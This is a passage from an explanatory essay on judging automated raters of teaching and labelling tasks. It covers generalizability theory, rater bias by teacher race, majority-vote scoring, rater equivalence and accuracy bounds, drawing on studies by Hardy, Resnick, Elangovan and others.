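The other ratings came from ChatGPT. In *Is ChatGPT a Good Teacher Coach?*, Wang and Demszky (2023) had it rate segments from the same lessons zero-shot, meaning without training on rated examples. One prompt asked for a number, another added the rubric's description of each score, and a third asked for reasoning before the number. The ratings cover four of the 13 items. ChatGPT received cleaner text than the encoders did, because Wang and Demszky chose segments with few inaudible passages and marked whether the teacher or a student was speaking.

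### The standard result

For each lesson, Hardy drew one human rater at random and compared that person's scores with those of another human, an encoder or a GPT model. The table gives the rank correlations for the four items that all of them rated.

| Item | Another human | Encoders | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher explanations | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Precise mathematical language | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
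| Dealing with student errors | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Student questions and reasoning | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.12 |

The correlation averaged 0.45 for the encoders and 0.31 for humans across all 13 items. The encoders also scored higher than the human raters on every item in quadratic weighted kappa. On stricter measures, they scored higher on 9 of the 13 items in Cohen's kappa and on 7 in exact agreement. The GPT ratings scored lower than the human ratings on every measure.

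The encoders can outperform a single rater because they learned from many. Correcting for random rater error raises their score on teacher explanations from 0.46 to 0.46 / √0.27 = 0.89. An evaluator who relied on this correction alone would conclude that the encoders judge teachers' explanations almost perfectly.

Results like this are common in research on rating teaching. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Using Language Models to Measure Instruction Quality*, trained several kinds of model on the same classroom data and on simulated lessons by trainee teachers. On the simulated lessons, the best model for each of five teaching skills correlated with the labels more highly than raters correlated with each other. The gap was largest on the skill where raters agreed least (0.56 for the model against 0.34 for the raters) and smallest on two where they agreed better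 (0.83 against 0.79, and 0.61 against 0.57).

In *Multimodal Assessment of Classroom Discourse Quality* (2025), a model that read transcripts had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.39 on teachers' questioning, compared with 0.23 between human raters. On the nature of classroom discourse, the model's kappa was 0.36, compared with 0.51 between humans. We would expect this pattern if noisy labels make the human level easy to beat. In *Automated Evaluation of Classroom Instructional Support with LLMs and BoWs*, Whitehill and LoCasale-Crouch (2023) reported a correlation of 0.48 for preschool classrooms and described it as approaching human reliability. As Hardy notes, that was the highest of 72 results, and picking the highest favours the model.

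On the classroom data, the models Xu and colleagues trained had lower correlations than Hardy's encoders, between 0.20 and 0.42 on the four items presented in detail. Their test was easier in one respect, because they divided the data at random by segment, so a test segment could come from the same lesson as a training segment. Hardy objects that they reported only the best of many models for each item, which makes it hard to know how well any one method would work elsewhere.

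### Separating the teacher from the lesson

A school that rates teachers wants to know how well a teacher usually teaches, and one lesson is only a sample. When two raters watch the same lesson, both of their scores reflect whatever made it unusual, such as an easy topic or a restless class, so their agreement is weak evidence that another lesson by the same teacher would get the same score.

Generalizability theory, an extension of classical test theory, deals with this by splitting the error term into several sources. Hardy models a score on one rubric item as

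score = overall mean + teacher + lesson + segment + rater + (teacher × rater) + remainder

The teacher term is how far this teacher's usual score lies above or below the mean. The lesson and segment terms are departures from that usual score on a particular day and in a particular part of the lesson. The rater term is how lenient or severe the rater is with everyone, and the teacher × rater term is the rater's added leniency or severity towards a particular teacher. A statistical model estimates the variance of each term. To separate the terms, it needs data with several lessons per teacher and several raters per lesson.

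Hardy's estimates for the human ratings, from a simpler version without the segment term, differ greatly between items:

| Share of variance (%) | Teacher | Lesson | Rater | Teacher × rater | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher explanations | 11.7 | 21.3 | 22.0 | 0.0 | 45.0 |
| Student explanations | 23.1 | 29.1 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 38.8 |
| Multiple solution methods | 12.7 | 51.0 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 28.1 |

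Raters agreed most on whether the class saw several ways to solve a problem, with a correlation of 0.47. But half of the variance on that item is between lessons by the same teacher, probably because only some topics suit several methods. Someone who observed one lesson would therefore learn much more about that lesson than about the teacher.

The generalizability coefficient is the teacher's share of the variance that can affect how teachers rank:

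reliability for teachers = Var(teacher) / [Var(teacher) + Var(lesson) + Var(segment) + Var(teacher × rater) + Var(remainder)]

The denominator leaves out rater variance because a rater who is equally severe with everyone does not change how the teachers rank. For teacher explanations, the result is 11.7 / (100 − 22.0) = 0.15. Severity does matter when the exact score matters, such as when a school sets a pass mark or has different people rate different teachers, so the dependability coefficient includes rater variance in the denominator, which gives 11.7 / 100 = 0.12.

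Across all items, the reliability for teachers was 0.114 for humans, 0.106 for encoders and 0.007 for GPT. The encoders' clear lead in correlation had gone. Single items varied much more:

| Reliability for teachers | Humans | Encoders | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher explanations | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Precise mathematical language | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Dealing with student errors | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
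| Student questions and reasoning | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Student explanations | 0.25 | 0.00 | not rated |
| Multiple solution methods | 0.13 | 0.37 | not rated |

The encoders still beat humans on 8 of the 13 items. But on teacher explanations, where they had a correlation of 0.46 with human raters, the estimated variance between teachers was zero. Hardy suggests they had picked up speech patterns that go with high ratings in general but are not specific to how well a teacher explains. This estimate was also zero for student explanations. The encoders could not identify the speaker, so they had no direct way to separate a teacher's good explanation from a student's.

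A result from Xu and colleagues fits this account. Their models rated student explanations almost as well from the teacher's words alone (a correlation of 0.35) as from the full transcript (0.37). They welcome this, because student speech is hard to record. Teachers often repeat and respond to what students say, so the teacher's words may carry real evidence about the explanations. But a model could also get the same result from general signs of a lively lesson.

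The encoders' ratings of individual lessons could still be accurate despite the zero. On teacher explanations, 21.3% of the variance in human scores comes from lessons and 11.7% from teachers. A model that tracked only the lesson part would agree with raters who watched the same lesson, yet show no stable differences between teachers. Such a model would be useful for giving feedback on a lesson but not for evaluating a teacher.

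The estimate of zero may also be imprecise. Hardy held out about a tenth of the data for testing, roughly 160 lessons. Unless those lessons came from a small group of teachers, few teachers had more than one, which leaves little information for separating differences between teachers from differences between lessons. The fitting procedure also often returns exactly zero when a variance is small. Hardy reports no confidence intervals for these coefficients.

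High reliability estimates also need caution. Hardy estimated the encoders' reliability by treating all five as separate raters. But they share a design and training labels, so if they all misjudge a teacher in the same way, the error counts as real variance between teachers. Such errors may account for part of the 0.37 for multiple solution methods. Studies of automated essay scoring offer one way to detect shared errors. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) compared two human raters with seven AI raters, analysing each group separately and also using a design that treated rater type as its own source of variance. Errors that all the AI raters make and the humans do not can then appear as a difference between rater types. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a preregistered audit of essay scoring, treats the stability of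 a model's scores and their validity as separate hypotheses.

### Comparing scores from different lessons

Next, Hardy tested whether models and humans respond to the same differences between teachers. When both rate the same lesson, they can agree because of something peculiar to that lesson or its transcript. Hardy therefore paired a human's score for one lesson with a model's score for a different lesson by the same teacher, so that only lasting features of the teacher could produce a correlation. Unreliability in the scores lowers this correlation, so Hardy divided it by √(human reliability × model reliability), the usual correction for attenuation, using the reliabilities for teachers.

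The corrected correlation between humans was 1.0 on all items, and most of the encoders' values were close to that. On this measure, Hardy rates the encoders as equal to humans for precise language and dealing with student errors, and worse for teacher explanations, where the correction is impossible because the encoders' reliability was zero. Hardy considers the comparison unclear for student questions. The GPT ratings did worse than humans on all four items, and Hardy concludes that they had no real relationship with the human ratings.

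Using different lessons is a good idea, but at reliabilities this low the corrected correlations are very imprecise. For dealing with student errors, the divisor is √(0.13 × 0.10) = 0.11, so the correction multiplies the raw correlation by almost nine, turning 0.11 into 0.96. With 1,500 independent pairs, the number Hardy drew in each round of resampling, a correlation near 0.1 has a 95% margin of about 0.05 either way, which the correction widens to 0.44. The true margin is wider because the same teachers appear in many pairs and the reliabilities are estimates. GPT's low values are imprecise for the same reasons, and its reliability was zero on two of the four items.

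The human value of 1.0 is weak evidence for a different reason. When two raters score different lessons by the same teacher, their scores share only the teacher term, so their expected correlation is roughly the teacher's share of the variance. Dividing that correlation by the reliability, which is roughly the same quantity, gives a value close to 1 whatever the raters respond to, even if they all reward a confident voice instead of a clear explanation.

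Hardy warns that a value of 1.0 does not mean perfect correlation and may mean that the measurement error is not random. The encoders' results therefore show that they were responding to more than chance features of single lessons, at least on the items where their reliability is well above zero. The results do not show that the encoders and humans agree closely about which teachers are better.

Asking models and people for their evidence shows more directly whether they respond to the same things. In *LLM-Human Alignment in Evaluating Teacher Questioning Practices*, Hou, Fütterer and colleagues (2025) compared the evidence that language models and human raters selected to justify their ratings of teachers' questions.

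### Estimating each rater's bias

Generalizability theory gives the total variance due to raters but does not show which rater is too lenient. Hardy used a three-level hierarchical rater model to identify such raters. The teacher's ability, at the top level, and the difficulty of the rubric item together determine the probability that a lesson deserves a 1, 2 or 3. The observed rating depends on the score the lesson deserves and on the rater's habits.

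The middle level keeps the estimate for a teacher from looking more certain than it is. If ten people rate one lesson, a simpler model would treat their scores as ten separate pieces of evidence about the teacher, and its estimate would look more certain with each new rating. In the hierarchical model, extra raters only make the estimate of that lesson's score more certain, and learning more about the teacher requires more lessons.

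The probability that a rater gives score k to a lesson that deserves score ξ is proportional to

exp{ −[k − (ξ + φ)]² / 2ψ² }

Here φ is the rater's bias, negative for severe raters and positive for lenient ones, and ψ is the rater's variability. For a lesson that deserves a 2, an unbiased rater with ψ = 0.5 gives the correct score about 79% of the time and splits the rest evenly between 1 and 3. If the same rater is half a point too severe (φ = −0.5), scores of 1 and 2 become equally likely, at just under 50% each. An unbiased but erratic rater with ψ = 1 gives the correct score only 45% of the time. An agreement coefficient would be low for both the severe rater and the erratic one, but an organiser could correct the severe rater's scores by adjusting them and would have to train or replace the erratic rater.

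The GPT ratings were too lenient by an average of 0.85 on the model's standardised scale. When Xu and colleagues asked ChatGPT to pick out passages in which a teacher dealt with students' errors, it also overestimated the quality of the teaching, and it chose leading questions unrelated to any error. In Wang and Demszky's original work, education experts judged that 55% of the passages ChatGPT highlighted were irrelevant. Hardy rates the encoders' bias as no worse than that of humans on three of the four items and as unclear on the fourth, student questions.

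Automated scorers can also differ from each other more than they differ from people. *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025) compared human raters, a conventional machine-learning model and a large language model on two tasks. The machine-learning model was the strictest, the language model was the most lenient, and the humans were in between. The variance due to severity rose from 0.25 on one task to 6.34 on the other, mainly because the language model's estimate moved from 0.93 to 5.19. A leniency correction calculated on one task could therefore be badly wrong on another.

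### Comparing bias by teachers' race

The same model can show whether a rater treats groups of teachers differently. Hardy estimated each rater's bias separately for Black and White teachers. If the rater is fair, lessons that deserve the same score get the same ratings whatever the teacher's race, and the difference between the two biases is zero. A negative difference means the rater is harsher on Black teachers. Comparing average scores cannot isolate this bias, because the averages also reflect any real difference between the lessons.

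Hardy reports an average difference of −0.62 against Black teachers in the GPT ratings, possibly because the models had seen relatively little African-American English in training. The encoders did as well as humans or better on the four items in the table, but all of them were biased against Black teachers on another item, which concerns developing mathematical generalisations. Fewer than 1% of the training labels on that item had the top score, so Hardy thinks the encoders probably learned too much from a few unrepresentative examples. The encoders had also beaten human agreement on this item (0.33 against 0.19), so the correlation did not reveal the bias.

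The analysis also identified a human rater who scored Black teachers much more harshly than other raters did, especially on the item for unclear presentation of mathematics. The rubric may be partly responsible. Its training material tells raters to ask what the teacher was trying to say, which is harder for someone unfamiliar with the teacher's dialect. Raters must also count the time students spend confused or off task, so the item partly measures classroom management.

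The comparison can reveal only differences between raters. If all 63 raters shared a bias against Black teachers, that bias would lower the model's estimate of the quality of those teachers' lessons. Every rater would then appear fair, and so would the encoders trained on their ratings.

### Projecting what a model would add

A decision study uses the estimated variances to predict how reliable ratings would be under an arrangement nobody has tried. Averaging over lessons divides the lesson variance by their number, just as averaging over raters does for the rater variance. The human variances for teacher explanations, given above, lead to these predictions:

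| Arrangement | Lessons observed | Predicted dependability |
|---|---|---|
| One rater, one lesson | 1 | 0.12 |
| One rater, five lessons | 5 | 0.25 |
| One rater, ten lessons | 10 | 0.29 |
| Two raters, five different lessons each | 10 | 0.40 |

Sending the same observer to ten lessons instead of five hardly improves reliability, because the observer's severity does not average out across lessons. Even with unlimited lessons, the reliability of one observer's ratings could not exceed 11.7 / (11.7 + 22.0) = 0.35. Adding a second observer improves reliability more than five further visits by the first would.

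Hardy extended this method to a human assisted by a model. In the projection, a school administrator rates a lesson after watching 15 minutes of it, while the model rates the whole lesson. With the combined ratings of three encoders, one administrator who visited two lessons would produce ratings as dependable as those of two administrators who each visited five. Two visits would replace ten, which Hardy reports as an 80% saving in human cost. Hardy counts the encoders as helpful for the items on precise language and dealing with student errors, and unhelpful for the item on teacher explanations, with the benefit unclear for student questions. Adding the GPT ratings would make human ratings less reliable.

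No school has tested the 80%, and the way the projection combines humans and models is generous to the models. It adds the variance between teachers in the model's scores to the variance between teachers in the human scores and counts the sum as signal:

combined dependability = (teacher variance, human + teacher variance, model) / (the same sum + error variance, human + error variance, model)

The GPT ratings therefore lower the projected dependability, because they contribute error and almost no variance between teachers. But the formula counts any stable difference between teachers in the model's ratings, whether or not it reflects their teaching. A program that gave each teacher a fixed score based on the spelling of their name would produce plenty of variance between teachers and no error, so adding it would raise the projected dependability. The projection is therefore only as good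 as the evidence that encoders and humans respond to the same qualities, and that evidence comes from the fragile corrected correlations.

Two other assumptions favour the model. Hardy points out that the projection treats the segments of a lesson as unrelated. A lesson that starts well often continues well, so 45 extra minutes of the same lesson probably add less than predicted. The projection also assumes that the administrator's rating stays independent of the model's. Schroeder and colleagues found that people who saw a model's suggestions moved towards them, and an administrator might do the same. Hardy advises against using the encoders in schools in their current state, even with a human involved.

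### Newer models and what students learned

The GPT ratings date from 2023, so their failure is weak evidence about later models. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) repeated the test with 16 newer language models, using the same segments and three kinds of prompt. The models agreed with one another more than with the expert raters. Each model's scores for different qualities of teaching were also more closely correlated than the experts' scores, as if they all reflected a single overall rating of the teaching. Models built for step-by-step reasoning did no better than related models that were not.

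Classroom talk may be an unusually hard case. Privacy laws keep most recordings of children off the internet, so language models' training data contains few real lessons. In addition, the human raters watched videos, while the models were given only transcripts. *I code or AI code* (2026) compared AI and human ratings on another widely used rubric, the Classroom Assessment Scoring System (CLASS). The ratings agreed most closely where quality shows in explicit, structured language. On the quality of feedback, the two sets of ratings correlated significantly and their averages did not differ significantly. Newer models may therefore rate some aspects of teaching much better than others.

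All the measures so far define good teaching by raters' judgments. Hardy and Kim added an outside criterion, the value-added measure, which estimates how much a teacher's students gained in test scores over a year compared with what their earlier results and circumstances predict. For each pair of lessons, they checked whether a model's ratings put the two in the same order as the value-added measure did. They summarized the results as Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the order always matches, 0 if there is no relationship and −1 if the order is always reversed.

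On dealing with student errors, tau was around −0.15 for typical single models, so they tended to give higher ratings to lessons by teachers whose students learned less. Weighting the models by their scores on a test of teaching knowledge lowered tau to −0.28. Restricting the analysis to lessons that several models rated identically did not help either, and unanimous ratings of behaviour management had a tau below −0.2. If the models' errors had been independent, combining the models should have improved the results, so the errors must be largely shared.

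Hardy and Kim also used generalizability theory to trace the sources of the mismatch with student learning. The choice of model accounted for about 7% of the variance in squared error and the choice of prompt for about 2%, so they conclude that switching models or rewriting prompts is unlikely to bring a reliable improvement. In the same table, however, all the terms that involve the model or the prompt, including their interactions with particular lessons and rubric items, add up to about 53%. The choice of model and prompt therefore matters a good deal for any one rating, but the best choice for one lesson does not predict the best choice for the next.

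Student learning is itself a noisy criterion. A value-added measure covers a whole year, while a rating covers a few minutes. Even the expert raters' scores had a tau of only 0.02 to 0.12 with the value-added measure, depending on the item, and Hardy and Kim needed a series of robustness checks to argue that this faint relationship was real. A model could therefore match the experts perfectly and still predict almost nothing about student learning. Results for trained models are more encouraging. *Measuring Teaching with LLMs* (Hardy, 2025), a follow-up to the encoder study, reports that custom models based on sentence representations again exceeded the average correlation between human raters, and that their scores, once aggregated, aligned with student learning.

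## Comparing a model with single raters and with panels

In the classroom study, Hardy compared each model with one human rater drawn at random. Evaluators who have several labels per item more often score the model against the majority vote. Resnick and colleagues argue that this is usually a mistake, and that evaluators should score the model against each rater separately and average the scores.

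### Why a majority vote can mislead

A score should estimate how useful a model's output will be to people. If a task has no objectively correct answer, different people want different outputs, so Resnick and colleagues define usefulness as the expected score against a person drawn at random. The score against one randomly chosen rater is then an unbiased estimate of usefulness. Averaging the scores against several raters makes the estimate more precise without changing its expected value.

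Scoring a model against a majority vote instead of a single rater changes its expected score. Suppose 60% of people would answer yes to each item, and a model always outputs yes. It agrees with a random person 60% of the time, but it matches the majority vote of three raters on 65% of items and of five raters on 68%. Its score approaches 100% as the panel grows, even though 40% of people still disagree with each output.

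Scoring against a majority vote can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose 95% of people find each of 40 comments toxic, and 45% find each of another 60 toxic. A filter that flags everything agrees with a random person 65% of the time, and a filter that flags nothing agrees 35%. Against the majority vote of a very large panel, the first filter scores 40% and the second 60%. The vote counts a 55–45 split the same as a 95–5 split, so the second filter gets full credit for comments on which people are almost evenly divided.

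For ratings on a scale, the choice between scoring a model against the panel's mean and averaging its errors against individual raters matters less if the measure is mean squared error. The two results differ by the variance between the raters, which is the same for every model, so the ranking does not change. Resnick and colleagues write that the two methods give the same result, which is true of the ranking but not of the errors themselves.

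The advice also applies to tasks that have a correct answer if obvious mistakes matter more than borderline ones. Missing a tumour harms the patient equally whether it was easy or hard to see, but the hospital faces more legal risk if 90% of radiologists would have caught it than if 60% would have. Scoring against single raters also penalises obvious mistakes more, since a wrong answer lowers expected agreement by 0.8 on an item where 90% of raters agree and by only 0.2 where 60% agree.

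The argument depends on how one defines usefulness. A platform that has promised to enforce the majority's standards would want the majority vote as its target. It also depends on each label being a sincere judgement. If raters sometimes click the wrong button, the single-rater score is biased too, as Resnick and colleagues acknowledge.

### Tasks with a correct answer

When a correct answer exists and all mistakes cost the same, a larger panel usually helps. Resnick and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is right 99% of the time, and raters who are wrong on 20% of the positive items and 30% of the negative ones. The classifier scores 74% against single raters and 88% against a majority of five. But no panel of fixed size is sure to give the correct score, and a larger panel can even put two models in the wrong order. They show this with three kinds of item:

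| Kind of item | Share of items | Raters who answer yes | Correct answer | Model A right | Model B right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear yes | 20% | 96% | Yes | 90% | 60% |
| Clear no | 40% | 10% | No | 60% | 80% |
| Nearly split | 40% | 54% | Yes | 80% | 50% |

Model A has a true accuracy of 74% and Model B of 64%. Against single raters, A scores 61.5% and B scores 61.4%, which is the right order. Against the majority vote of three raters, A scores 63.1% and B scores 63.3%, which reverses the order.

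The reversal happens because A's largest advantage is on the nearly split items, where human labels are hardly better than chance. A vote of three makes the labels on the clear items much more reliable but barely improves those on the split items, so B's lead on the clear "no" items counts for more. By the same calculation, a vote of seven restores the right order, with A ahead by about 0.1 points.

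Reversals like this are probably rare. In another example from Resnick and colleagues, which uses a different measure, the order reverses only if one model's accuracy on positive items is between about 95.9% and 96.1%. In the table, both methods hide nearly all of a ten-point lead, which is a more serious problem than the reversal.

Resnick and colleagues conclude that evaluators of such tasks should obtain the true answers for at least a sample of items. They expect this to be possible in most cases, because objective facts usually become known eventually. This is less convincing for tasks like deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where many researchers assume there is a correct answer but no later event reveals it.

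### Rater equivalence

A score against single raters is hard to interpret alone. In the example where 60% of people answer yes to everything, no model can score above 60%. Resnick and colleagues therefore compare the model with human panels of different sizes. Rater equivalence is the size of the smallest panel whose combined judgement scores as well as the model. To find it, an evaluator needs several labels per item and follows these steps:

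1. Set aside one rater's label for each item as the evaluation label, and draw a benchmark panel from the remaining labels.
2. Combine the panel's labels into a single answer for each item.
3. Score the panel's answers and the model's answers against the same evaluation labels.
4. Repeat this for many random splits of the labels (Resnick and colleagues use up to 200) and average the scores.
5. Do the same for each panel size, plot the panel's average score against its size, and find where this "power curve" reaches the model's score.

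In the earlier two-class example, raters who are right 80% of the time match each other on 68% of items, and a model that is right 85% of the time matches a rater on 71%. A panel of two also matches another rater on 68%, because breaking ties at random adds no information. A panel of three matches on 73.8%. Linear interpolation between these two panel sizes gives 71% at about 2.5 raters, which is the model's rater equivalence. This corresponds to using two raters for about half of the items and three for the rest.

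The rule for combining the panel's labels strongly affects the result. A poor rule wastes information and lowers the panel's score. More people are then needed to match the model, which makes the model look better than it is. This matters most when the answers are probabilities and the measure is cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. For example, one simple rule uses the share of yes votes as the probability of yes. When the only vote is a yes, this rule predicts yes with near certainty and incurs a large penalty whenever the evaluation rater disagrees.

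Resnick and colleagues designed a better rule, the Anonymous Bayesian Combiner. For each pattern of votes, it calculates how often the next rater voted yes on other items with that pattern. If the next rater voted yes on 90% of the items with two yes votes and one no, the rule predicts 0.9 for a new item with those votes. They prove that with enough items, this rule gives panels the highest possible cross-entropy score and therefore the model the lowest rater equivalence. The proof treats raters as interchangeable, so if some are much better than others, a rule that gives their votes more weight could raise the panel's score further.

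They applied the method to three systems from earlier research:

| System | What it predicts | Rater equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw's classifier | Whether a rater sees a personal attack in a Wikipedia comment | 7.63 |
| CredBank's classifier | Whether a rater considers a news event "certainly accurate" | 0.48 |
| Reddit's vote totals | Which of two images a person prefers | 2.39 |

The result for Jigsaw's classifier was measured after calibration, which adjusts its probabilities to match observed frequencies. Without calibration, the classifier was equivalent to only 4.24 raters. Both figures are imprecise because the power curve is nearly flat there, so a small change in score changes the equivalent number of raters by several. The classifier's creators had found that it did better than groups of three people and worse than groups of five, but they scored it against a ten-person majority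 on a different sample of comments.

CredBank's classifier shows how rater equivalence can expose a weak model. The classifier's categories barely help predict how raters will label an event, although the precision and recall its creators reported, 50% to 75%, might seem adequate. Raters labelled 79.7% of all events "certainly accurate", and the rate was between 77.6% and 83.1% in each of the four categories. Asking one person about 48% of the events, and predicting the overall rate for the others, would be as informative as using the classifier.

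Most of the Reddit images had hundreds or thousands of votes, but the vote totals were less informative about people's preferences than a poll of three people. The same totals would have been equivalent to 11.41 raters under the simple rule based on vote shares.

The method counts every match with a human label as a success, so it rewards a model for making the same errors as the raters. In the earlier example where all raters give long essays a bonus, a model that reproduces the bonus has a correlation of 0.71 with a single rater. No panel, however large, would have a higher correlation, so the model's rater equivalence is infinite. A model that measures quality perfectly and ignores length has a correlation of 0.55 and is equivalent to about 1.6 raters.

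### Bounds on human and model accuracy

A model can be more accurate than its raters even when the correct answers are unknown. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) looked for a way to prove this from agreement alone. They derived an upper bound on the raters' average accuracy and a lower bound on the model's accuracy. If the model's lower bound exceeds the raters' upper bound, the model is more accurate than the average rater.

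The upper bound follows from the fact that two raters must agree whenever both are right. Assume that when one rater is right, the other is at least as likely to be right as usual. Two raters with accuracy q are then both right on at least q² of the items, so they agree on at least that share. Hence

average rater accuracy ≤ √(average agreement between raters)

Raters who agree on 81% of items can be right on at most 90% of them. The strict version of this bound also counts each rater's perfect agreement with themselves, which makes it loose when there are few raters. Xu and colleagues mostly use a tighter version that leaves out this self-agreement, but it can fail if raters differ in skill. For example, if one rater is always right on a two-class task and another is right 60% of the time, they agree on 60% of items. The bound is then 77%, although their average accuracy is 80%.

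The lower bound on the model's accuracy is its score against the combined human labels. This bound requires that wherever the combined label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the correct answer as any particular wrong answer. On a two-class task, this means the model reproduces at most half of the wrong labels. The model with a score of 90% and a true accuracy of 80%, described in the discussion of shared errors, violates this condition because it reproduced all of the wrong labels.

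Xu and colleagues tested the bounds on tasks with known answers. They generated 100 images of coloured objects and 100 of shapes, and ten crowdworkers judged which colour or shape was most common in each. The workers were right 84% of the time on colours and 54% on shapes. Both assumptions held, and the better of two computer vision models exceeded the upper bound for humans once there were more than four workers on the colour task and more than six on the shape task. However, the models learned from generated images, not from the workers' answers, so they could not pick up the workers' mistakes. The test therefore did not cover the case where the second assumption is most doubtful.

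They also applied the bounds to published results on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and SNLI, a set of sentence pairs similar to MNLI:

| Test set | Upper bound for raters, tight version | Upper bound, strict version | Model | Lower bound for model | Confidence that it beats the average rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.939 | 0.960 | BERT-large | 0.949 | None |
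| SST-2 | 0.939 | 0.960 | StructBERT | 0.971 | 62% |
| SNLI | 0.879 | 0.904 | Pretrained Transformer | 0.899 | 93% |
| SNLI | 0.879 | 0.904 | SemBERT | 0.919 | 99.99% |

The confidence figures account for sampling error but not for the possibility that the assumptions are wrong. These models were trained on human labels from the same datasets, so they may have learned some of the errors in the test labels. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of true labels to check the assumptions. On a version of the film-review task with five levels of sentiment, the best model scored 0.591, below the raters' upper bound of 0.660, so the method could not certify any model. A model can score below that bound and still be more accurate than the raters, so this result does not show that the raters were better.

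### Results by level of human agreement

A single agreement score combines items that everyone finds easy with items that people disagree on. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) separates them by grouping items by how many of the five raters chose the majority label. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha between the human raters, and between the human majority label and the majority label from repeated runs of Claude 3 Sonnet.

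| Raters who chose the majority label | MNLI: between humans | MNLI: model and majority | SNLI: between humans | SNLI: model and majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Five of five | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Four of five | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Fewer | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.37 |

On MNLI as a whole, the model agreed with the majority slightly better than people agreed with each other, but its lead came entirely from items where the raters disagreed. On the 58% of items where all five raters agreed, the model's agreement was well below theirs. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that noisy labels create an illusion that the model approximates the human majority.

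They illustrate this with a simulated labeller that chooses answers at random. If two people disagree on an item, a third label cannot make the agreement worse, because it either matches one of them or adds another disagreement. On a test set where people disagree on most items, random labels can therefore appear to agree with people as well as people agree with each other. The random labeller's weakness becomes obvious only as the share of items with consistent human labels grows.

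The comparison within each group is not entirely fair. Alpha between humans is 1.00 in the unanimous group because Elangovan and colleagues selected items on which those same people agreed. The earlier study that relabelled MNLI pairs showed that a new rater would not reach 1.00 either. If five raters independently label items from two equally common classes, each with 90% accuracy, their unanimous labels are almost always right. An equally accurate sixth rater would match those labels on 90% of items, for an alpha of 0.80. The model's alpha of 0.83 therefore does not prove that it was worse than a single person. A fairer test would set one rater aside before grouping the items, then compare both the model and that rater with the others.

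Grouping items by rater agreement still helps locate the model's mistakes, since labels are most trustworthy when all raters agree. Claude 3 Sonnet disagreed with 11% of the unanimous labels on MNLI and 20% of those on SNLI. Few of these disagreements are likely to be the raters' fault, because all the raters would have had to misread the item in the same way.

Grouping also revealed an error in how Mistral Large 2 used the rating scale on SummEval, a set of summaries that three experts rated from 1 to 5. For coherence, the alpha between the model and the experts' median rating was 0.49 overall, close to the 0.55 between the experts, but only 0.35 on summaries where the experts were unanimous. The experts' median was 5 for more than 24% of the summaries, but the model hardly ever gave a 5 and never gave a 1. People tend to agree most at the ends of a scale, so the error showed up in the unanimous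 summaries. Rank correlation did not reveal it, because it rose from 0.56 on all summaries to 0.62 on the unanimous ones.

Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for each level of human uncertainty. Where disagreement reflects real differences in opinion, they also propose comparing whole distributions of ratings. An evaluator groups the items by median human rating and measures the Jensen-Shannon divergence between all the human ratings and all the model's ratings in each group. This divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. The final measure is the average across groups, weighted by their size:

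binned divergence = Σ (share of items in group r) × JS(human ratings in group r, model ratings in group r)

The measure does not assume that each item has a single correct rating, but it can miss serious errors on individual items. If people rate a summary 1 and the model rates it 4, the other ratings in the group may hide the mismatch. The paper therefore recommends using the measure alongside the results for each level of agreement.

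### Experts, crowds and models as judges of empathy

The choice of human raters can matter as much as how an evaluator combines their labels. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) compared the ratings of three communication experts, a varying number of crowdworkers and three language models on 200 conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support. The raters answered 21 questions, such as whether the response gave practical advice, drawn from four rating schemes.

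The median weighted kappa across the questions was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between the experts' median rating and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.33 between the experts' median rating and the crowd. (Kumar and colleagues give the last figure as 0.20 in their discussion, but 0.33 matches their figures for the individual questions.) Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. An evaluator who used only the crowd's labels as the gold standard would therefore have marked down a model for agreeing with experts.

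The model scored slightly higher than the experts (0.60 against 0.58), but it was compared with the median of three experts, which is less noisy than a single expert's ratings. If kappa behaves like a correlation and the median is about as reliable as an average, another equally good expert would reach about 0.68 against the panel. By this estimate, the model was somewhat worse than a single expert. Northwestern University's press release on the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026), describes the models as judging empathy almost as well as experts, which fits this estimate better than it fits the medians of 0.60 and 0.58.

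Agreement between the experts and the model also varied by question. Kappa was 0.86 for whether the supporter encouraged the other person to elaborate, but 0.17 for whether the supporter dismissed the other person's emotions. Pairs of experts reached 0.35 to 0.51 on the second question. The overall median does not show this weakness on a question important to emotional support.

Kumar and colleagues warn that F1 scores against a single gold label can mislead on such tasks. On one seven-point question, the crowd's F1 was 16.4 out of 100 when only exact matches counted. When they converted the same ratings to yes or no, F1 ranged from 45 to 94.7, depending on where they divided the scale. F1 also tends to fall as the number of points on the scale rises, so scores from different scales are not comparable.

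The ratings of people seeking support could also serve as a standard, instead of agreement with experts. On the six questions for which these people rated the responses, they agreed more closely with the crowd (median kappa of 0.33) than with the experts (0.11). The crowd may have understood better than the experts how it feels to receive such a message, or, as Kumar and colleagues point out, the crowd and the support seekers may both have rated generously.

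### A test for replacing human raters

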